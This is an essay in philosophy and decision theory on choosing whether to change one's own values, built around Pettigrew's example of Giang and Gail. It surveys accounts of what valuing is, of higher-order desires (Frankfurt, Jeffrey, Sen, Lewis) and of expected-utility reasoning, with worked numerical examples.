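# Changing One's Values: Whether Current or Preferred Values Should Decide, and Why Thinking Well of a Value Is Not Adopting It

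## The question and the terms it needs

People's values change over their lives, sometimes because of choices they make, such as having a child, emigrating, taking a job with a strong culture, or spending time with new people. Moral philosophers and decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, have asked how someone should make such a choice when it could change the values they would normally use to decide. A related problem, about motivation, is that people can admire values, and even wish to have them, without having them.

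Both problems arise in an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). Giang values seriousness in everything: the books he reads, the films he watches, his career, his conversations with friends. He places no value on frivolity and cannot understand how others do. When his friends joke, he knows that he could join in and might even enjoy it, since he has a dry wit, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Yet he is unhappy to be like this. He wants to keep his preference for seriousness but value it slightly less, and frivolity a little more. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, and he feels sure that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually come to match hers. Should he spend more time with her?

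Evenings of banter with Gail are a waste of time according to Giang's current values but well spent according to the values he would like to have. So before he can answer, he has to settle which values to use in judging the change. The case also raises the question of what Giang is still missing, which would remain even if someone told him exactly what to do. He already thinks Gail's balance is better than his own and wants it, and he has the wit to joke and could enjoy joking, yet he does not value frivolity.

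### Giang's values and the values he wants

A value system is the whole set of things an agent values for their own sake, with their relative weights. In Giang's value system, seriousness weighs a great deal and frivolity weighs nothing. The words "for their own sake" matter because people's preferences often shift without any change in what they value in this way. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) give the example of someone offered one of two lottery tickets. She wants a winning ticket all along, but is indifferent between the two until she learns that the left-hand one is the winner. Strohmaier and Messerli call her new preference for that ticket derived, and contrast derived preferences with the fundamental preferences they come from. Similarly, if Giang read that jokes help his colleagues concentrate, he might start telling jokes at work for the sake of the serious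 project they share, without any change in his value system.

Giang's current values are the ones he holds at the time of choosing, whether or not he is glad to hold them, though in fact he is not. His preferred values are the ones that, at the time of choosing, he would most like to hold, which are Gail's or something close to them. The two sets differ only slightly, and the puzzle does not depend on a dramatic change.

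A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences or values to have, such as Giang's wish to care a little more about frivolity. A summary of psychological research on such wishes, *second order preferences*, mentions a smoker who wishes they did not like cigarettes. Pettigrew says he enjoys reality television and spy fiction but would prefer to enjoy Handel and Virginia Woolf. He also describes a preference one level higher, that of a person who dislikes their own snobbery in wanting better tastes and wishes to be at peace with their low-brow ones. He finds anything above that level far-fetched.

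To adopt a value is to come to hold it, so that it guides feeling and choice as one's own. If Giang made it a rule to laugh along on Fridays, he would have changed his behaviour without adopting a value. He would have adopted Gail's balance once the hour of joking no longer seemed wasted to him. In Pettigrew's account, this would happen gradually through spending time with Gail, so Giang can decide to see more of her tonight but cannot in the same way decide to value frivolity tonight.

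Much of the literature passes over these differences. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) treats values, preferences, desires and wants as interchangeable, and says his argument doesn't depend on distinguishing them. That is reasonable when the topic is which option to pick, but less so when it is what Giang lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a long philosophical tradition reads "A is preferred to B" as "A is better than B". That reading leaves no way to describe a man who judges one value system better but would rather keep another. In the sense Giang's case needs, valuing something means caring about it in a lasting way that shapes emotion, attention and action. Philosophers disagree about how much this requires beyond belief.

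### Four attitudes to someone else's values

A person can think another value system is good, think it is better than their own, want to hold it, or hold it. They can have each of these attitudes without having the next.

Thinking a value system good is the least demanding of the attitudes considered here. In a post on major life decisions for Oxford University Press's blog, Pettigrew writes that he considers many other ways of assigning value legitimate and reasonable, although they differ greatly from his. He does not rank them above his own. Giang could have had this attitude to Gail when they first met, thinking that Gail's way of being was a fine one for Gail.

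It is harder to see how someone could think other values better than their own and not want them. Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* describes an overnight switch of preferences. The person's friends would come to share the new enthusiasms, and the person would wake up with deep knowledge of how to find and appreciate the things they now prefer. The writer would still refuse, expects readers to refuse too, and wonders whether this is because people like having the preferences they have. This is one writer's guess about readers, and preferences that would suit a person well are not quite the same as preferences the person judges better. But suppose Giang firmly believed that Gail's balance was the wiser one, yet was fond of his own severity or suspected that his oldest friendships depended on it. He would then judge her values better and not want them, without contradiction,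 because he can care about things other than which value system has more merit.

Pettigrew describes Giang as wanting values he does not hold. Giang cannot understand how anyone values frivolity, yet he thinks that Gail, who does value it, has things about right. These attitudes are consistent if he can judge her balance from the outside, for example by seeing how well she lives and works, without being drawn to the things she enjoys. That would also explain why thinking more about the merits of frivolity might not lead him to value it.

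People do not always develop the four attitudes in the same order. The smoker has a liking that they do not want to have. A person can also want to have certain values without thinking them better. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, is choosing between a job as a conservation officer and a place on a police training programme, where she would have very little freedom to direct her own work. Someone in her position might want to place more value on conformity simply because the police job would then frustrate her less.

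### What expected utility theory leaves out

The question of which values to use arises most sharply in expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory's slogan is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number representing how strongly the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent performs the act. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, someone deciding whether to apply to a university puts the chance of acceptance at 40 per cent. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20, and applying and failing has a utility of −10 because of the wasted effort. The expected utility of applying is therefore 0.4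 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2. Not applying brings no gain or loss, so its expected utility is 0, and the applicant should apply.

The applicant supplies both the probabilities and the utilities, and the theory gives a rule for combining them. The rule can handle new information. If the applicant hears that the university has doubled its intake, the 0.4 goes up and the 20 and the −10 stay the same. But the rule needs a single utility function, and Strohmaier and Messerli observe that traditional decision theory supplies one by assuming that the agent's preferences are stable. This assumption is harmless for everyday choices. In his Oxford University Press post, Pettigrew gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on the way to a friend's house. He can reasonably expect to care about staying dry as much on the walk as he does at the door.

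The rule does not settle which set of values Giang should use. Suppose he is certain how each choice will turn out and, with invented numbers, that his present regard for seriousness and frivolity gives a utility of 10 to keeping away from Gail and 7 to seeing more of her. With Gail's balance of the two, the utilities would be 5 for keeping away and 8 for seeing more of her. The rule recommends keeping away on the first set and seeing more of Gail on the second, but it gives no reason to prefer either set. Giang also cannot decide by noting that 10 is larger than 8, because utilities, as Pettigrew explains, are like temperatures in having no privileged scale. Doubling every number in a utility function and adding one leaves it representing the same values. Utilities can therefore be compared within one function, but comparing them across two requires a further argument that puts both on a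 common scale.

Pettigrew came to this problem after struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued, as it had for some of his friends. He starts from the common view that people should decide on the basis of what they believe about the world and what they value in it. When what they value changes, he asks, "to which values should we appeal when we make our decision?" Susanne Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, disputes how much practical help his answer offers but accepts that the problem is real. Her example is a job with constant travel, which may look like good luck at 20 and a burden at 40.

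Some would say there is no gap to fill. Strohmaier and Messerli report the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's view that an agent facing a possible change should maximise expected utility using their current probabilities and utilities. Pettigrew also considers a subtler reply, which he credits to Sarah Moss, that a person's present utilities already include everything they value now, including how much consideration they want to give to the values they hold at other times. Giang's wish to be more like Gail would then be part of his present utility function, and he could calculate expected utility as usual.

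Whether Moss's reply works depends on what a utility function is. Those Pettigrew calls constructivists start from an agent's preferences between options and treat utilities as a way of representing them. Pettigrew concedes that the reply is correct for a constructivist. He is a realist, who thinks that utilities stand for real states of valuing, and that these states, together with beliefs, produce preferences between options. A realist can distinguish Giang's local utilities, which are what he cares about at a given time, from his decision-making utilities, which are the ones he should use to decide. Pettigrew then has to explain how the decision-making utilities should relate to the local ones. A drawback of the distinction is that it requires an account of where the decision-making utilities come from. But it fits Giang, because his contempt for frivolity and his wish to be rid of that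 contempt look like two different facts about him, and a single total would hide the conflict between them.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit drew a more radical conclusion. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021), an essay on her work, explains the comparison. Planning the week's groceries is a medium decision, which can be made by weighing pros and cons. Choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes is a small one, where there is nothing to weigh and the shopper just picks. A big decision threatens to alter what she called the rationality base, the stock of beliefs and desires from which a person decides. The essay gives an example close to Giang's case, a friend from another culture whose tastes and habits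 differ from one's own and whose company over a long period would probably make one's own like hers. Ullmann-Margalit held that nobody can make such a choice rationally, since any calculation would rest on the outlook the choice would change, but she hoped that people could at least make it reasonably.

Her conclusion seems too strong to apply to Giang. She had in mind crucial, irreversible changes, while his is slight, gradual and, as far as anyone knows, reversible. The philosopher L. A. Paul made another difficulty famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014): a person cannot know beforehand what it will be like to be a parent, and so cannot put a value on it. Giang avoids this difficulty because he has a living example of the result in front of him. If he can describe both outcomes and put numbers on them by either set of values, his remaining problem is choosing which set to use.

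### Three sets of values to choose by

Giang could judge the change by his current values, by his preferred values, or by the values he would come to hold. Strohmaier and Messerli divide the debate in much the same way. They discuss deciding by present preferences, by higher-order preferences and, more briefly, by future preferences alone. They give most space to Pettigrew's proposal, a weighted average of a person's past, present and possible future preferences, which mixes sets of values rather than adding another.

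In Pettigrew's example, the values Giang would prefer to have are also the ones he would come to hold, since he wants Gail's balance and her company would give it to him, but the two can differ. Suppose that seeing Gail one evening a week would bring him to her balance, while seeing her every day would carry him well past it, to a taste for frivolity that he now finds excessive but would then find delightful. His current regard for seriousness favors keeping away from her, his preferred values favor seeing her once a week, and the values that daily company would give him favor seeing her every day. The values he would come to hold also depend on which of these he does, and if he keeps away, they may well be the ones he already has.

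## Believing something valuable and valuing it

Giang already thinks Gail's balance of seriousness and frivolity is better than his own, yet he is impatient with jokes. His impatience would be hard to explain if valuing something were only believing it valuable, and he would seem to have little left to acquire. Many philosophers now think that valuing takes more than this belief, but they disagree about what else it takes, and so about when someone like Giang has adopted a new value.

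Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, cites the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of the Icelandic sagas, medieval prose narratives about Iceland's early settlers and their feuds. Svavarsdóttir distinguishes judging the sagas valuable from valuing them, which means being emotionally and motivationally invested in them. Suppose a reader called Hanna studied the sagas at university. She can explain what makes their clipped dialogue good, and she would defend them against anyone who called them crude. But she has not opened one since her exam and does not miss them. Hanna judges the sagas valuable, meaning that she believes they are good and worth caring about, but she does not value them.

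### What valuing adds to the belief

The most influential account of what Hanna lacks comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who describes valuing in *The Afterlife* (2012) as a complex syndrome of attitudes and dispositions. A disposition is a tendency that shows only in certain conditions, as sugar's solubility shows when the sugar is put in water. Believing that something is valuable is one part of valuing it. A person who values the sagas is normally also prone to various emotions about them, experiences those emotions as merited, and treats certain facts about the sagas as reasons when deciding what to do.

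The emotional part of valuing is the easiest to see. If Hanna read that a fire had destroyed a saga manuscript, she would agree that this was a loss, but someone who valued the sagas would be upset. A good new translation would please them, and a careless one would annoy them. These feelings arise only when something prompts them, so a devoted reader can go weeks without feeling anything about the sagas and still value them.

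Valuing something also requires thinking that it merits the feelings one has about it. Suppose Hanna cried one night over the burning of Njál in *Njál's Saga*, then felt embarrassed and blamed lack of sleep. She would have had the emotion without thinking, as a devoted reader does, that Njál's death calls for tears. Kubala, who explains the account using opera, says that the condition about merit must at least exclude people who are embarrassed when the end of the third act moves them.

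Hanna's planning shows that she does not treat the sagas as a source of reasons. A saga reading group meets near her flat on Thursdays. For a devoted reader this is a reason to keep Thursdays free, though a sick child or a deadline could outweigh it. Hanna knows about the group, but she does not think of the sagas when she plans her time, even to rank them below her other interests. Scheffler also sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. He thinks people who value something see reasons to help preserve it themselves, whereas Hanna is content to know that some library is looking after the manuscripts.

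This account explains what it is for a person to value something, and is meant to leave open what makes a thing valuable. Scheffler made this point in the interview *death afterlife justice and value*, when the interviewer, Marshall, took him to be offering a theory of value itself. He said his account rules out the idea that valuing is simply a kind of desiring or believing, but is compatible with a range of views about what it is for something to be valuable. Hanna could therefore think that the sagas' greatness is a plain fact about them, or that it depends on how human readers respond. Either way, she would still not value them.

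The philosopher Gary Watson at first equated valuing something with judging it good, but later changed his mind. In 1975 he identified a person's values with the principles and ends they would state, in a calm and honest moment, as defining a good life. In 1987, as Kubala notes, Watson wrote that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good". He called this a mistake because people are not always motivated by what they judge good. Hanna and Giang show the problem with the earlier test. In a calm and honest moment, Hanna might well include great literature such as the sagas in her description of a good life, and Giang would include some of Gail's lightness. Yet Hanna would still leave the sagas on the shelf, and Giang would still sit through his friends' jokes thinking they were a waste of time.

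### Whether valuing requires the belief

Believing something valuable may not be enough for valuing it, and Kubala argues that it is not necessary either. His main example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless because athletes earn far more than their usefulness to society warrants, fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and spectators mostly waste their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and talks about football with friends. Spain's goal in the final frustrates him, Germany's defeat disappoints him, and he considers both feelings appropriate. He meets all of Scheffler's conditions for valuing football except believing that it is valuable.

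At this stage Rafael has not noticed the change in himself, so an objector can say that he does believe football is valuable, or is ready to, but has not put it into words. Kubala replies that the only evidence for this hidden belief would be Rafael's new feelings and behaviour. These would then explain why anyone credits him with the belief, and would be more basic than it. Later, someone points out to Rafael how he has been acting and asks whether following football is worthwhile. He still says no. A defender of Scheffler could suggest that Rafael really values the buzz of the tournament, and that he does think the buzz valuable because it brings people together. Kubala would test this by looking at what Rafael does after the tournament. If he keeps following matches and still cares who wins, he probably values football itself.

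Kubala also describes a viewer who loves a trashy television show and cannot name anything good about it. The viewer finds the show relaxing but doesn't value it only as a means to relaxation. People give up a mere means without any sense of loss if something else does the job, and this viewer would be upset to lose the show even if others were more relaxing.

The television case depends on whether the viewer can think sadness appropriate when the network cancels the show without thinking the show was any good. Kubala points out that people feel that anger is appropriate when someone insults them, without thinking that insults are good. This comparison doesn't seem to help him much, since anger at an insult is appropriate because the insult is bad, whereas sadness over a loss seems appropriate only if the thing lost was good in some way. His other example, sadness at the end of a friendship,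 fits that pattern too. He could still say that the viewer's attachment is enough to make the sadness appropriate, and he says something close to this.

The two philosophers are closer than this suggests. Some people hold that believing a thing valuable partly consists of believing that one's emotions about it are merited. Jahn and Beck (2023) report in *Do you believe in Deep Down?* that Scheffler allows these people to drop the belief from his list as redundant and keep the rest.

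Rafael is nearly Giang's opposite, since he values something he does not judge valuable. But he came to value it the way Giang hopes to, by spending time among people who already cared about it. Kubala's check would also work for Giang. If he started looking forward to evenings of banter, he might value Gail rather than the frivolity. Joking when she was away would be a better sign that he valued frivolity itself.

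### When a new value counts as adopted

If Scheffler is right, a person can adopt a value in stages. *The Afterlife* describes the reverse process, in which people stop valuing something. Scheffler asks readers to suppose that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their deaths. A cancer researcher who knew this might see less reason to continue, feel less excitement when the work went well, and come to doubt that it was worth doing. Each of these changes could be partial or complete. Someone acquiring a value could likewise gain its parts at different times. Giang has begun to form the belief, and he could develop the emotions well before he treats a chance to joke as a reason for doing anything.

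Michael Smith's simpler account leaves less room for stages. He holds that "valuing is believing valuable", and that to believe something valuable is to believe that people have normative reason to act in certain ways towards it, meaning that some consideration really does count in favour of doing so. A person would then adopt a value as soon as an argument or experience convinced them that something was valuable, so Hanna would have valued the sagas ever since her course. Smith's supporters could say that the course convinced her only that the sagas are well made, not that she has any reason to read them. But she might accept that she has such a reason and still feel no desire to read them. Giang's case is less clear, because he may think Gail's value system better than his own without thinking frivolity itself worthwhile.

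Other philosophers identify valuing with desire. According to Jahn and Beck, Gilbert Harman thinks that valuing is a particular kind of desiring, but says he cannot specify which kind. Unless we know which kind, it is hard to say when someone has acquired a new value. Chris Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting something. In the first, a person is merely disposed to try to get it. In the second, the person is genuinely attracted to it, which involves something like enthusiasm. Heathwood is writing about wellbeing, but the distinction is useful here too. If Giang laughed along on Fridays because he had made it a rule, he would want to join in only in the first sense. David Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, so on his view Giang would already value frivolity.

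An example in Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur* suggests that someone can believe a thing valuable and desire it without valuing it. Peta thinks ice cream sandwiches are delicious and, oddly, a better source of vitamins than fruit. She is eating one and wants to finish it, but mainly because her friends have bet that she would eat one, not because of anything she thinks good about it. Without the bet, she would hardly ever buy one. Zhang doubts that this is really valuing. Peter, by contrast, eats an ice cream sandwich every Sunday because of what he thinks good about them, and would be upset if he had to stop for his health. By this standard, Giang would not have adopted Gail's balance if he wanted to joke only to please her, even though he judged the balance a good one. He would have to want to joke because of what he found good in joking.

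In Michael Bratman's account, a person values something when they desire it and have set themselves a policy of treating that desire as a source of justified ends when they deliberate. Giang could probably adopt such a policy tonight, but he would still have to wait for the desire to develop.

Other accounts explain valuing by emotion. Some philosophers identify it with a single state, caring, so that Hanna would come to value the sagas when they began to matter to her. Rossi and Christine Tappolet reject this account, along with those based on belief, desire or a combination of states. They argue that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it, and that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. Philosophers usually take a sentiment to be a lasting tendency to have a range of emotions about one object. Someone who loves a friend, for example, tends to be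 glad when the friend succeeds and afraid when the friend is ill. If Rossi and Tappolet are right, Giang could come to value frivolity in one way but not another. He might grow fond of it without becoming devoted to it, which would probably be enough for the small change he wants. This view fits the variety of things people value, since valuing a friendship doesn't feel much like valuing prose style. But hatred is a sentiment too, so the account needs a criterion for which sentiments amount to valuing.

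Jahn and Beck argue that these debates have mostly missed a more basic choice. Valuing something might consist of the dispositions, which they call the surface account, or of an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and normally causes the dispositions, the layer account. They describe Barak, who was attentive to his partner, Abby, for years. He then becomes seriously depressed, forgets what she needs, hardly reacts to her good or bad news, and has no energy to work through their problems. He still sincerely says that he values their relationship. On the surface account, he no longer values it. A supporter of the layer account can say that he does, and cite his statement as evidence that the underlying state is still there.

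On the surface account, a person has adopted a value once they have enough of the right dispositions, strongly enough. Supporters may disagree about how much is enough, so there may be no exact day when Giang starts to value frivolity. On the layer account, he could have the underlying state before his behaviour changed much, or keep it through a bad year in which he never joked. What he says about himself would also count for more. But we can't use the layer account to decide whether he values frivolity until someone specifies the underlying state. He may already have it if it is a belief that frivolity is valuable, but not if it is a desire or an attraction.

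Jahn and Beck leave the choice between the two accounts open, because they expect it to depend partly on what people want the concept for. Researchers who want to explain behaviour by its causes in the mind may prefer the layer account, while the surface account gives people a reason to examine how they actually live. They also note that someone could choose the surface account because it encourages self-examination, apply it to themselves, and discover that they only say they value self-examination.

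The surface account is more useful for deciding whether Giang has adopted a value, because he wants to feel and choose differently, and an underlying state that changed neither would not give him that. Barak is a harder case for this account, but he might still have the dispositions, with his depression keeping them from showing. Jahn and Beck consider that reply and set it aside, because they define a disposition more simply, by what a person would actually do when the occasion arose.

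A stricter standard would require the new value to become part of who the person is. Zhang places Petra in the same ice cream shop. She studies the history and craft of ice cream and sees herself as a connoisseur. Zhang calls her attitude thick valuing because it is part of her practical identity, or who she is as someone who plans and acts. Even a thick value may not be the person's own, because people can acquire thick values in ways that prevent them from evaluating what they are acquiring. Zhang thinks that acting on such values is inauthentic. Requiring thick valuing every time someone adopts a value would also be too demanding for Giang, who doesn't want to become known for his frivolity.

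### Whether the gap is a fault

Hanna might feel uneasy about not caring for books she thinks great. Kubala denies that this kind of gap has to be a failure of rationality or wholeheartedness. Valuing takes time and feeling, which are limited, but people can in principle judge any number of things valuable. Someone who valued everything they judged valuable would have to follow every art, sport and science and be upset by every setback in each, so having values involves leaving some good things out. In the interview with Marshall, Scheffler suggests that much of the pressure to form values at all comes from knowing that life is short, which forces people to consider what is worth doing with their time.

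This seems right about Hanna. The sagas may be worth valuing, but not everyone who recognises their worth has to value them. Zhang describes a music lover who judges death metal to be good and may even have gone to several concerts, but decides it isn't for her because the headaches aren't worth it. She hasn't misjudged death metal or let herself down.

Scheffler also thinks that most people consider many things valuable that they do not themselves value. A critic can accept that this happens but deny that it is typical. People often call something valuable on hearsay, as when they have gathered that the sagas are great literature without forming a view of their own. When they have formed a view, they usually feel something about the thing too. Jahn and Beck point out that Scheffler allows that even believing something valuable may bring some emotional vulnerability. So Hanna, who has a real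 opinion of the sagas but no feeling for them, may be unusual.

The objection is fair, because Scheffler's claim is about how often something happens and needs more support than a few well-chosen examples. But a slight pang at news of a burnt manuscript falls well short of valuing the sagas, which also involves giving them some weight in one's plans. If a slight pang were enough, people would value almost everything they had an opinion about. Giang's case does not depend on how often people believe something valuable without valuing it, since the critic accepts that this happens.

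Limited time and feeling excuse Giang less easily than Hanna. Hanna judges the sagas good, but she has never concluded that she should care about them more and about something else less. Giang's judgement is about that kind of trade-off. He judges Gail's value system better, including its weights, so he has already taken into account that an evening spent joking is an evening not spent reading. Gail has no more hours in the day than he has, and Giang's dry wit suggests that he doesn't lack the capacity.

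Giang's feelings also conflict with his judgement, whereas Hanna's do not. She feels nothing about the sagas, and nothing in her view of them implies that she should. When Giang's friends joke, his impatience feels justified to him, yet on reflection he thinks he gives frivolity too little weight. He is more like a teacher whom Jahn and Beck describe. She sincerely says that girls and boys can be equally good at mathematics, but she consistently overrates the boys and underrates the girls, and has to force herself to show appreciation for the girls' skills. Most people would think something had gone wrong in her, even if she had never chosen to react this way. Giang wrongs nobody by being bored at a party, but he is inconsistent in a similar way.

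Eric Schwitzgebel, who treats beliefs as patterns of disposition, would say there is no clear answer to whether the teacher believes what she says. Someone could doubt Giang in the same way. If he never did or felt anything that reflected his opinion of Gail's balance, we could reasonably ask whether he held that opinion or had only learned to say it. But he is unhappy with how he is and is thinking about seeing more of her, which is some evidence that he does hold the opinion.

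So the gap does seem to be a flaw in Giang, at least in that his attitudes do not fit together. It is less clear that he is to blame for it, since he cannot decide to value frivolity, just as Hanna cannot decide to be moved by Njál's death. He could be at fault for not spending more time with Gail, since that is up to him. But this assumes that he should act on his judgement of her values rather than on the values he has now.

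## Wanting to have different desires

Giang's wish for Gail's balance of seriousness and frivolity is a higher-order preference. Philosophers have discussed such preferences at length since Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*). Frankfurt was writing about freedom, not about changing one's values, but his distinction between wanting to have a desire and wanting that desire to determine what one does is necessary for understanding Giang's case.

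### Frankfurt's addict and physician

In Frankfurt's terminology, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as the desire to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "desire" broadly, so a person can desire something without knowing it, without feeling anything at the prospect, or while desiring something else much more. We therefore can't predict whether someone will smoke a cigarette just from knowing that they desire one. A person's will, as Frankfurt uses the term, is the desire that leads them to act, or would if they acted. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has what he calls a second-order volition.

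Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He has a first-order desire to take the drug and another to refrain. He tries everything he can think of to resist the craving, but always fails. He also has a second-order volition: he wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does. Frankfurt thinks that by taking this side, the addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the desire to take the drug. This is why he can meaningfully claim that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is his.

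Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with a second addict, whom he calls a wanton. The wanton has the same craving and may also have a desire to refrain, but he does not care which desire he acts on. He may think hard about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who acts on that craving.

The physician treats addicts and wants to crave the drug himself, because he believes he would help them more if he understood what the craving is like. Feeling the sensations that go with craving would not be enough. He wants the desire itself, which means being inclined, at least a little, to take the drug. Yet he does not want to take it. His desire not to may be undivided, and getting the drug today would satisfy none of his current desires. If he did come to crave it, he would have a desire that he had intended all along to frustrate, and he might even arrange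 in advance to be unable to get any. So he wants to have a desire without wanting it to determine what he does, which in Frankfurt's terms is a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Unlike the physician, Giang would want his new taste for frivolity to affect how he spends his evenings. Unlike the addict, he may not yet have the desire he wants to be moved by, because he sees nothing in frivolity. Frankfurt thinks that a second-order volition requires the first-order desire to be there already. For example, a man who wants to be moved by a desire to concentrate on his work must already want, to some degree, to concentrate on it.

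In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions a possible exception. Someone might admire another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what that is, and it would not follow that he already has that person's desires. Giang's admiration for Gail is similar, although Giang knows quite well what Gail enjoys. He wants to acquire a desire he lacks and to be guided by it once he has it, which seems to be what wanting a new value involves. Giang therefore has more to do than the addict, who would have what he wanted if his craving disappeared overnight. Giang could lose his regard for seriousness just as suddenly and still not enjoy a joke.

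### Preferences among preferences

Decision theory works with comparisons between options, so to describe Giang, a decision theorist needs a way to write down a comparison between preferences. Richard Jeffrey provided one in *Preference among Preferences*, a paper in The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974). The standard symbol for "is preferred to" is ≻. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists usually put bundles of goods on either side of it, whereas philosophers usually put propositions there. "I prefer tea to coffee" is itself a proposition, so it can also go on one side of the symbol.

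Take a smoker who is thinking about next month. Let S be the proposition that he smokes next month and A the proposition that he abstains. He prefers smoking:

S ≻ A

But he would prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining:

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

The bracketed preferences are ones the smoker might have next month. He does not contradict himself, because he does not prefer abstaining to smoking. In the second formula, that preference appears only as one he would like to have.

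It can still seem that a sensible person could not have both preferences. If the smoker would rather smoke, a preference for abstaining would presumably cost him something he wants. Jeffrey's decision theory lets us check this. In that theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker sees three possibilities for next month:

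| What happens next month | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 0.6 | 4 |
| He prefers smoking, but abstains | 0.3 | 0 |
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 0.1 | 8 |

Smoking can happen in only one way, so its desirability is 4. Abstaining can happen in two, so its desirability is (0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 8) ÷ 0.4 = 2, and he therefore prefers smoking to abstaining. But the desirability of preferring smoking is (0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 0) ÷ 0.9, or about 2.7, and the desirability of preferring abstaining is 8, so he would also prefer to prefer abstaining. Abstaining looks unattractive to him because he would probably spend the month wanting a cigarette. He would most like to abstain without minding.

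Both preferences come from one set of numbers, so they are coherent. But the result depends on the middle row. If he were certain to do whatever he preferred, he would smoke exactly when he preferred smoking, so smoking and preferring to smoke would have the same desirability. The same would be true of abstaining and preferring to abstain. He could not then rank smoking above abstaining and also rank preferring to abstain above preferring to smoke.

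This causes some trouble for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who is always overpowered by his craving. If he knows that he will take the drug whenever he craves it and only then, and he would rather be free of the craving, then by Jeffrey's method he prefers abstaining. That is not absurd, since part of him does want to abstain, but it leaves out the craving. A preference gives the overall result of comparing two options, and Frankfurt's account is partly about the conflicting desires behind that result.

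Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, extended the idea from single preferences to whole rankings in *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974) and *Rational Fools* (1977). Suppose Giang is considering three ways to spend Friday evening: reading (R), watching a documentary (D) and bantering with friends (B). He can rank these in six ways. His current order is R ≻ D ≻ B. He would most like to have R ≻ B ≻ D, in which reading still comes first but banter is no longer last. He might put B ≻ R ≻ D second, his current order third, and B ≻ D ≻ R, with reading last, near the bottom. Sen called a ranking of rankings like this a meta-ranking. It suits Giang's problem better than a single comparison because he wants only a small shift and could overshoot. With a meta-ranking, he can identify which changes would be improvements even if he never reached the order he most wants.

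Sen was mainly interested in morality, and one of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so selfish prisoners both confess and serve longer than if they had both kept quiet. Two prisoners who cared enough about each other to keep quiet would do better, even by selfish standards. Sen pointed out that the prisoners don't need to have these preferences, as long as they act as if they did. A prisoner who ranks the unselfish preferences highest could therefore mean that they are morally better, that he wants to have them, or only that he wants both prisoners to act that way. So we can't tell from someone's meta-ranking whether they want other values or merely think well of them.

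According to Bianchi's *Shifting Values* (2016), the economist Albert Hirschman held that a change of tastes is a change of values only when the person has first formed a meta-preference, or higher-order preference, for it. A change that simply follows prices does not count. By this test, Giang's values would change if Gail's company changed him as he hopes. But the test seems too narrow. Rafael never formed a wish to care about football, yet he seems to have acquired a value when he drifted into caring about it during a tournament. Hirschman also thought that the conflict between meta-preferences and preferences comes from disappointment, as when people dissatisfied with private consumption turn to public causes. Bianchi argues that the conflict has other sources too, which involve both thought and feeling. Giang may be an example, since he has noticed how well someone else lives.

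### Lewis on valuing as desiring to desire

David Lewis used second-order desires to explain valuing in his contribution to a 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston). According to a summary of the reprinted paper (Lewis 1999), he proposes that something of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Whatever those conditions are, the definition also requires an account of what it is to value something. Lewis's answer was that to value something is to desire to desire it.

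Lewis reached this answer by elimination. He thought valuing could not be a feeling, because the feelings that go with valuing different things are too varied. He also denied that it is a belief, partly because he wanted valuing to be closely connected to motivation and did not think a belief could guarantee a desire. That left desire, but a person can desire something without valuing it. An addict may desire his high and hate himself for desiring it. Lewis thought this addict doesn't value the high, because he doesn't desire to desire it. He values ordinary sobriety, because he desires to desire that.

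The proposal accounts well for some people who have lost their motivation. In his part of the symposium, Michael Smith cites Michael Stocker's observation that despair, illness or exhaustion can leave someone able to see all the good they could achieve but without the will to pursue it. Smith concludes that a person who judges an action desirable but has no desire to do it is to that extent irrational. On Lewis's view, the person may still value the good, because they may still desire to desire it. Barak, whose depression stopped him from looking after his partner, could value their relationship in this sense if he wished that he wanted to look after her.

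The physician is a problem for Lewis because he desires to desire the drug. On the simple version of the proposal, he therefore values it, which is plainly false. The same would be true of someone who wanted a craving for spinach to lower their blood pressure. A defender of Lewis can reply that valuing something requires desiring the desire for its own sake, and the physician wants the craving only for its effects on his work. But Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a man who is curious about what addiction is like. If he wanted the craving simply for the experience of it, he would meet the stricter condition and still not value heroin.

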